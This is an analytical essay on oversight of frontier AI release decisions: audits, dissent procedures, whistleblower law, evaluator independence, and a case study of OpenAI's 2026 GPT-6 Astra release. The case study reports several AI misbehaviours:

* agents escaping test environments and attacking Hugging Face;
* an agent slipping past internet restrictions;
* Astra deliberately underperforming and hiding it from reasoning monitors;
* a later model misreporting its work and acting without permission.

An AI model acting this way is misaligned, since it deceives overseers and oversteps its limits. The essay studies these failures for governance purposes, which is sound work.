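Gomez and colleagues distinguish between model, system and governance audits. A model audit checks whether the model's tests and filters work. A system audit covers the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit covers who may decide what, how staff escalate a problem, and what happens when leadership overrides a recommendation.

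The governance audit comes closest to testing whether an assessment could have changed a decision. It is also the cheapest and least disruptive, because auditors work mainly from documents and interviews, and its findings stay valid longest because reporting lines change more slowly than models do. Its weakness is that good procedures can coexist with bad practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known software flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who confirmed only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had met and voted could likewise miss that the vote was based on poor tests.

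An auditor wouldn't have to read every file. Suppose a company made 20 release decisions in a year and bypassed its own procedure in three of them. If the auditor picks five files at random, the chance of missing all three is

(17/20) × (16/19) × (15/18) × (14/17) × (13/16) ≈ 0.40

so she has a 60% chance of finding at least one. With ten files, the chance rises to 89%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that she recognises a bypass when she sees one. She should also read the file of every flagship model, whatever the random draw produces, because leadership has the strongest reason to interfere there.

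A developer can staff the function in several ways, each with a drawback that Gomez and colleagues describe.

| Who does the audits | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | They know the company, and its secrets stay inside | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Employees with outside specialists | Inside knowledge combined with outside expertise and credibility | It takes more coordination, and responsibility can become blurred |
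| An outside firm only | Quick to set up, and looks independent | Secrets leave the company, and the firm may also want to sell it other services |

One proposal is to keep a head of audit inside the company who can call on outside specialists. This seems sensible, but a company that moves safety staff into audit would also need a waiting period, or those staff could be auditing controls they had designed.

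Timing is harder, because companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier releases at roughly 110 days. Three models could therefore come out between one audit and the next. Quarterly audits would take a lot of time from the same few safety staff. Even a rapid review, for example after a release without the required sign-off, takes six to eight weeks, which is longer than the gap OpenAI planned between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal auditors therefore can't approve each launch, but they can find out afterwards whether reviewers influenced the decision, and leaders who expect that inquiry may behave differently.

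Auditors also need access to contracts, drafts, calendars and interviews if they are to find out whether leadership had already made up its mind. These could embarrass the company, but few of them would help anyone steal a model or build a weapon. The security objection is stronger for model weights, which are dangerous to share, and for details of safeguards, which could help an attacker. Without the records and interviews, auditors can confirm that a procedure exists but not that anyone follows it. Gomez and colleagues report that audits related to the 737 MAX found that Boeing staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

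### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

A colleague who disagreed with a decision was there when it was made, whereas an auditor may arrive months later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for hearing such disagreements, called the Differing Professional Opinions program. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge an established position on almost any technical, legal or policy matter related to the agency's mission.

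The NRC's directive (2023) sets out the steps for handling an employee's disagreement. She first talks to her supervisor, and most disagreements should end there. If hers doesn't, she submits a form. A program manager and the head of the Office of Enforcement check that the matter is eligible and assign it to a senior manager. They also consult the employee as they set up a panel of colleagues who know the subject. After the panel reports its conclusions, the senior manager decides and explains the decision to her in writing. If she appeals, the senior manager must state his views on the contested points, and the case goes to the agency's top official or to the commissioners themselves. The agency aims to finish the first stage within 135 business days and an appeal within 77.

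Several smaller rules protect the dissenting employee. She can prepare her case during working hours. If she wants to stay anonymous, a manager can submit it for her. Her use of the program may not be held against her in appraisals, and she can ask the agency to publish the file. In return, she must carry out the tasks that follow from the final decision, even if she still disagrees.

Michael Peck, once the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that new research on nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his view and, in September 2014, his appeal, and the plant kept running. Senior officials still had to answer his argument in writing, and the dispute became public.

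The NRC's inspector general audited an earlier version of the program in 2000 and a special panel examined it in 2002, which led the NRC to revise the rules. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the agency's dissent procedures from staff, managers, power companies and campaigners, on matters such as independence, trust and the quality of reviews. Harrison confirmed from the agency's tracking data that the procedures were slow, but the tracking systems held no data on the other concerns.

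The best available evaluation cannot establish whether the program leads to better decisions. Harrison also warns against judging the program by the number of cases, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. For example, staff may file fewer cases because managers listen earlier or because staff have given up. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing.

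Harrison thought an ombudsman could help the NRC settle disputes more informally, and recommended publishing more about outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results had improved after it made differing opinions more visible. But the NRC's problems have continued, and in June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. One of the workshop's four sessions partly covered improving the dissent procedures.

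An AI company couldn't copy the program unchanged, because the two time limits add up to 212 business days, or about ten months, and by then the disputed model might be obsolete. The NRC has another procedure that fits a release better, in which an employee can formally refuse to concur with a draft that comes to her for approval. A developer could adopt this procedure for risk assessments, with a limit of a few days, and keep the slower one for disputes about standing positions, such as where a threshold should lie or whether staff surveys are good evidence.

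### What developers and California offer

AI companies' channels for raising concerns are mostly for reporting broken rules. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and the company promises to investigate it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of possible breaches, and the company's October 2024 policy let staff make them anonymously. These channels are less suited to a reviewer who thinks everybody followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion, which is the kind of disagreement the NRC's procedure is meant to handle.

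OpenAI employees do seem to have spoken up. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* (2026) relays a New York Times report of 29 September that employees had told executives about weaknesses in security and model testing. Staff were already worried about security and monitoring before some of the company's AI agents escaped from their test environments. Under a procedure like the NRC's, executives would have had to give these employees a written answer with reasons.

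California's SB 53 legally protects some of these employees. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

| | NRC program | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
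| Who can use it | Nearly all employees and contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What it covers | Almost any disagreement related to the agency's mission | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| Who examines the concern | A panel, set up in consultation with the employee | Whoever the company chooses |
| What the employee learns | The decision and the reasons for it | Monthly updates on the investigation and any action |
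| What she can do next | Appeal to the top of the agency | Go to the attorney general or a federal authority |
| Who else learns of it | Staff and sometimes the public | Directors and officers, at least once a quarter |

The act is strongest on retaliation. An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. A company with weak records may not be able to meet that heavy burden.

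SB 53 gives much less protection to ordinary professional disagreement. If a tester complains that the company allowed too few days for a test, the act doesn't protect her complaint, even if she is right, unless she reasonably believes that the short schedule creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the act. Protection also depends on who receives the report. Eligible recipients include the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not METR or any other outside evaluator.

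### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw reports for 12 launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, which The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) dates to 3 October.

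Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. In passages quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, and that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to show, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching.

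OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It had just cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave the reply some support. The company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

Robinson's criticism carries weight because few people knew the reports better, and because a hurried schedule limits what testers can find. But complaining about pace is different from claiming that leaders rewrote a report or dictated its conclusion, since an honest team can produce a weak assessment when it has too little time.

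The other case, OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers on 1 October, is more contested. Tomek Korbak worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz documents in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or OpenAI. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

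OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

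The three dispute this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which had been part of his job. He got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's e-mail. She had once needed that access for work, and says she asked the IT department to remove it but it never did. In a joint letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that board members and senior executives had known about their contacts with outsiders.

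A later Wall Street Journal story, relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, gives more of the company's side. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, partly in disappearing messages. Its security team had started looking for a leak after a September article about the design of one of its models. The team called the researchers in, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats. The researchers deny breaking any rules and say they weren't the source of the article.

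Outsiders can't settle this, and both sides may be partly right. Safety researchers see some of a company's most valuable secrets, and no developer could let each of them decide alone what to share. But a company can also enforce a real rule selectively. If many employees discussed their work with outside researchers and OpenAI fired only the outspoken ones, its statement would be true, but the company would still have punished dissent. To find out, someone would have to compare these cases with how the company treated other staff who did similar things. An internal auditor who reported to the board could do that without making any secret public.

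SB 53 could protect the three if OpenAI dismissed them for warning executives of a catastrophic danger. It doesn't cover dismissal for what they told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on the act's list of protected recipients.

The effect on the researchers' colleagues may matter more for future assessments than who was right. A tester who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid all such conversations. The researchers wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", and that employees were now unsure where they stood. Mowshowitz observed that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI said nothing. Their silence could mean fear, though most employees would stay quiet about a dispute like this anyway. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators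 and who can approve exceptions. Giving dismissed employees written reasons would also help.

### Who chooses and pays the outsider

An outside reviewer doesn't have a job at the company to lose, but may want to be hired again. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

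Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A favourable report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant complied. Even if every plant within the limit passed, only 41 of every 93 plants that passed, or 44%, were within it, compared with 41% of all plants.

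Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. A developer that adopted only the easiest change might get little of the benefit.

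Experts can be biased by which side they think they work for, as well as by money. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

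The gap was largest, up to 0.85 standard deviations, on a psychopathy checklist that requires a lot of judgement. It was smaller on a tool that relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. The experts' pay did not depend on the scores they gave. They had only a brief meeting with a lawyer, and working with a company for months might well create more loyalty.

The two experiments suggest different reforms for AI. The Gujarat experiment supports having someone other than the company choose and pay its reviewers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or an independent body could assign each assessment at random to a qualified evaluator. Few evaluators are qualified, but choosing at random among even four would stop a company from picking the most lenient. A second evaluator could repeat a tenth of the tests without warning.

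Repeating tests works best where there is something definite to measure. Engineers in Gujarat could take a second reading from the same chimney. An AI evaluator can rerun a hacking test, but can't measure whether a model's remaining risk is "low". For questions of judgement, the forensic experiment suggests hiding the client's identity from reviewers where possible. Reviewers could score transcripts from several companies' models with the names removed. They would sometimes recognise a model by its style, so it also helps if they deliver their findings to the board or a regulator instead of to the team whose work they reviewed.

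### The terms METR works under

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how far present practice is from this. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic answered written questions, gave interviews and went through a checklist of assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong or limited. Gomez and colleagues point out that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers and didn't directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. Because this method depends on the company answering accurately, it is weakest when a reviewer has reason to doubt the company.

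METR's 2026 review of the section on automated research also relied partly on Anthropic's summaries, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. When a company has that power, readers of a favourable review can't know whether the company has blocked an unfavourable one. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are better in this respect because a finding can't be removed just for being unwelcome.

METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free use of models and computing credits. This avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat. But METR still can't do its work without access, which may matter more than a fee in this field, and a company can decline to invite it back.

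Anthropic's rules for outside review go further than these examples. When a Risk Report requires outside review, the company promises to choose reviewers without major conflicts of interest and to show them the full text or a minimally redacted version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice, so executives can't pick the reviewers alone, but the company still has more control than it would if a regulator assigned reviewers at random.

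In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and on 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also expand outside access. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already let METR staff and a Redwood researcher work from its offices for six days. Their report described the investigation as brief.

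Outside evaluators who visit for only six days depend heavily on employees who can tell them which logs to ask for. Korbak had that job for METR and Redwood, and OpenAI dismissed him about a month after the report came out. Even if the company had good grounds, the next employee in that role will probably be more careful. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation, but more visits may not produce much more information if its staff are afraid to talk to evaluators.

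### Two California bills

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the final law requires them only to describe how they use outside assessors.

In its original form, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Supporters hoped that specialist bodies would keep up with the technology better than a state agency could. But developers could have chosen among the certifiers, which would have given certifiers a reason to compete by being lenient, and the legal protection would have made a lenient certificate even more valuable.

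AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, set standards for their conduct, including rules on conflicts of interest, and given the public a way to report misconduct. It would have done some good, because anyone can call themselves an AI auditor.

Neither bill became law in 2025. SB 813 stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee, while AB 1405 passed the Assembly but not the Senate. Both would have left the choice of auditor to the company under review. The auditors in Gujarat were already licensed professionals working under official rules, but they passed most plants that were over the limit.

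## The release of GPT-6 Astra as a test case

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the "Critical" threshold of its Preparedness Framework, in this case for cybersecurity. The company says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its other models had broken into Hugging Face, so its leaders had a recent reason to fear Astra as well as a commercial reason to release it.

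Most of the dates below come from three OpenAI publications: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The campaigners at Not For Private Gain collected the earlier dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
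| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| Between the attack and 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules |
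| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause, keeps its largest planned training run on hold and promises to change its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and calls Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI again pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
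| 28 September | OpenAI drops the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra |

### The decisions to carry on

Before the break-in, people at OpenAI decided several times to carry on. In May, a team noticed that agents were communicating with each other when they shouldn't have been, but didn't understand what it meant. The June advice and the July restart followed. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, which by then had publicly disclosed the attack.

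Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to see afterwards, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the responders also had less evidence than they should have had. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. That earlier judgement limited what anyone could see in June, so the responders may have given honest advice based on poor evidence.

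OpenAI has since changed the rule for doubtful cases. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A junior employee working on a weekend now needs much less courage to stop it, because someone has to justify continuing, whereas in June someone would have had to justify stopping.

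### Safeguards for a model that already existed

The framework in force when Astra arrived listed safeguards for models at the High threshold but none for models at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had intended to add those before any model reached that threshold. It had not done so by the night of 6 August, when its staff concluded that Astra might already have reached it. OpenAI released the model four weeks later. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising its protections "at the moment of need" instead of drawing them from existing standards.

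This matters for a review group because reviewers can't judge whether safeguards are sufficient without something to compare them with. For Astra, they had the framework's general requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and whatever the engineers were building that month. If a company writes a standard and meets it in the same four weeks, the standard will tend to require about as much as the engineers can finish, even if nobody cheats.

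OpenAI also gave strong signs that it planned to release Astra. On 7 August, before it had settled the rating, it was testing whether its safeguards were fit for "a deployment of these capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it.

OpenAI responds that it slowed down and added the protections before launching Astra. It held back its largest run for longer than the two-week pause and suspended much of the work on Astra until it could move it to more secure environments. It encrypted copies of the model, required alignment tests before staff could use a new version, and extended its internal monitoring to customers. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and acknowledged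 "great cost and delays" to its research. It could also fairly argue that a detailed list written in 2023 or even 2025 would have been guesswork, because its staff later learned a good deal about containing such models from the Hugging Face attack.

This is a good argument that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but a weaker one that anyone independently checked the result, because a company can add real protections and still judge them by a standard it invented for that release. OpenAI could have reduced the problem with little effort by writing an interim standard of two or three pages before the final tests, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could then have held the engineers to.

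It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the rule it did have, which was to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards. Some training of Astra continued in August under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it specified safeguards in its posts as it went along. But a cautious company would treat a model as Critical once it can't rule the rating out, as OpenAI did for many of its security controls. The second argument depends on whether a blog post counts as specifying a safeguard, and the framework's drafters probably intended something firmer.

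### The rating and the verdict on safeguards

OpenAI had to judge both how dangerous Astra was and whether its protections were adequate. The public evidence of honest review is much stronger for the first judgment than for the second.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an outside security lab called Irregular saw the model succeed against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but never against a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have emphasized that limit. OpenAI's own experts tested the model further by having it attack a widely used browser, under supervision but without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Rather than record the test as inconclusive, they asked the model to try the official version, and it succeeded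 in another 12 hours.

A Critical rating could also help OpenAI's business, however. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, and customers may well be impressed by a model whose hacking ability is officially rated Critical. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges when the lab Irregular tested its ability to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the jump in ability wasn't just marketing. But the results include no success against a fully hardened target, so they can't confirm that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. They also don't show whether the protections were good enough.

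OpenAI's published results on the protections are mostly encouraging. With its normal settings, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for the version for vetted defenders. Without OpenAI's other filters, the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms looked for ways to bypass the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

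The monitoring is more worrying. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI presented the monitoring of Astra's reasoning as a second line of defence in case the model took harmful actions of its own accord. It promised to be open about the remaining risks, but didn't mention that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this two days later, on the day of the release. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

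OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately failed and hid it without being prompted. As reassurance, it pointed out that it had seen this behaviour mostly when it asked for it, and that in a different test a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. Still, good test scores are somewhat less reassuring when a model can hide deliberate failure. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6% for its predecessor.

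A reasonable reviewer could have weighed all this and approved the launch, since Astra also behaved better than its predecessor on most alignment tests. Outsiders would need to see how the SAG weighed it. OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. This suggests that the two agreed, though OpenAI does not say so directly. The report is confidential because parts of it would help attackers.

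### The committee's part in the release

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a launch, and the first Critical model seems an obvious one for it to review. None of OpenAI's posts between 7 August and the day of the release mentions the committee. It may well have examined Astra and cleared it, since OpenAI had said that the SSC would oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and its members almost certainly knew about the new model. But outsiders can't tell when the committee gave any clearance or whether it asked for anything, though a single published line from its minutes would be enough to show both.

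On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He is well qualified for the committee but joined slightly too late to take part in this decision. He would attend the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that the restructuring agreements required by late October. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult when the report is confidential and the minutes are unpublished.

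### Looking for the six signs

OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, which is suspicious because the same post described a new wave of attacks by its testers as still under way. According to the later system card, searches for new techniques had found more ways to get Astra's help with attacks, and OpenAI had responded to them but was still testing the fixes. Testing of this kind never really finishes, so a company has to stop at some point. But if OpenAI had set the 3 September launch date before those results came in, only dreadful results would have changed the plan. The SAG's dated recommendation and the edit history of the launch calendar would show which came first.

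Less is known about whether OpenAI had already committed to a release date. It gave a small group of testers early access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and an expected stock market listing gave it a general reason to want a strong product soon, but neither bound it to a date. Its contracts with the first business customers might have, and a lawyer could quickly check whether OpenAI signed them before 1 September and whether they let it postpone. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but it intended that run for future versions of the model, so it could still have held back Astra's launch.

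OpenAI considered at least one alternative to a full release, because it chose one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describe a launch in stages, with businesses first and the most dangerous abilities held back. Semafor compares it with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The staged launch was better than the sham options in a slanted option paper, since the gap between 2.4% and 92% means ordinary customers got a much less dangerous product. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone worked out the downsides of waiting until the framework had a section on Critical models, or of giving the whole model only to vetted defenders. If staff wrote an option paper, it would show whether anyone did.

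The drafts of the Safeguards Report are private, but the system card has a public list of changes. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It explained which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how one of them related to the Hugging Face attack. It also removed a chart comparing models on one measure, saying that this would reduce confusion. These changes improved the card by making it more careful, but they reached readers after the launch. The caveats may have been in the internal report and been left out of the public version in the rush to publish, which would be a failure of publication. It is also possible that nobody had thought of them, which would be a failure of review. Determining which happened would require seeing the earlier drafts.

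There is no published vote or list of objections from the SAG. The closest the system card comes to dissent is a note from the UK AI Security Institute that it had limited time and couldn't finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra carried out longer tasks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four senior safety people who left OpenAI around this period, including the head of safety systems, but doesn't give their reasons, so their departures may have had nothing to do with Astra.

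The most useful testimony about dissent comes from three people OpenAI dismissed. A week after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent the SSC and the SAG a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they wrote that before the dismissals staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Tomek Korbak had worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, so he knew the weakest part of the safety case well. The three had no obvious reason to flatter their former employer, though they did want to show how much it had lost. Their account suggests that someone who objected to Astra's release in August could have said so, but it doesn't show whether anyone did or what reply they got. They also warned that colleagues have since become afraid to speak, which would make silence in later reviews harder to interpret.

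### Four changes of course

The sixth sign is whether a review has ever changed a decision. OpenAI changed course at least four times between July and October, but two of those changes followed accidents. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The September pause came after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. In response, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days.

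This was a marked change from June. In July OpenAI had resumed testing within three days, whereas in September a much smaller lapse stopped its most important work. Leaders had become less willing to press on after an incident. But leaders learn about an accident whether or not anyone has written a good assessment, so the pause is better evidence of their caution than of their reviewers' influence. It also came about three weeks after OpenAI had declared its new controls good enough to restart the largest run. The lapse may have been in another part of the company's systems, but it counts somewhat against that judgement.

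The delay to Astra in August is better evidence, because Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed its release because of test results and expert opinion, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time. An assessment changed what the company did, at least for a few weeks. How much it changed is unclear, since OpenAI hasn't published the launch date it had planned before 7 August.

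OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, where it often launches products. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). This is the clearest public case of an internal finding leading OpenAI to drop a product. It also shows that the company's alignment tests can produce a result it doesn't want, since GPT-6 Astra had done well on similar tests less than a month earlier.

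Customers would have noticed the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that misreports what it has done and goes ahead without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a sales director might also have voted against it. GPT-6 Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors, a weakness most customers would never discover, and OpenAI released it anyway. The two decisions are consistent with a review process that works well when safety and sales favor the same decision, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the two conflict.

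It would help to know what standard the models had to meet. Jain criticized GPT-6.1 Astra for being worse than its predecessor in two respects, while OpenAI defended GPT-6 Astra largely on the grounds that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the rule is that each model must behave at least as well as the last, the reviewers applied it both times. But that rule would also pass a model that behaves slightly better and is far more capable, even if it is more dangerous overall. A written standard dated before either model was tested would show whether OpenAI used a fixed threshold or compared each model with the last.

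OpenAI's leaders may also have wanted to be told to cancel the launch. By late September, Sam Altman had publicly called for slower development, and training was already on hold. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development. In August, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, had told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would leave without a pause.

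How much the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra shows about independence depends on whether leaders wanted to launch it. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an observer thinks it equally likely that none, half or nine tenths of OpenAI's reviews follow a decision to release. If leaders wanted both launches, Astra's approval and GPT-6.1 Astra's refusal raise the probability that all reviews are independent from 33% to about 59%, and cut the probability that nine tenths follow the decision to under 8%. If leaders already wanted to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, its refusal is not evidence of independence, and Astra's approval alone puts those probabilities at 29% and 37%. The observer would know which figures to use from the launch plan as it stood on the morning the researchers first objected.
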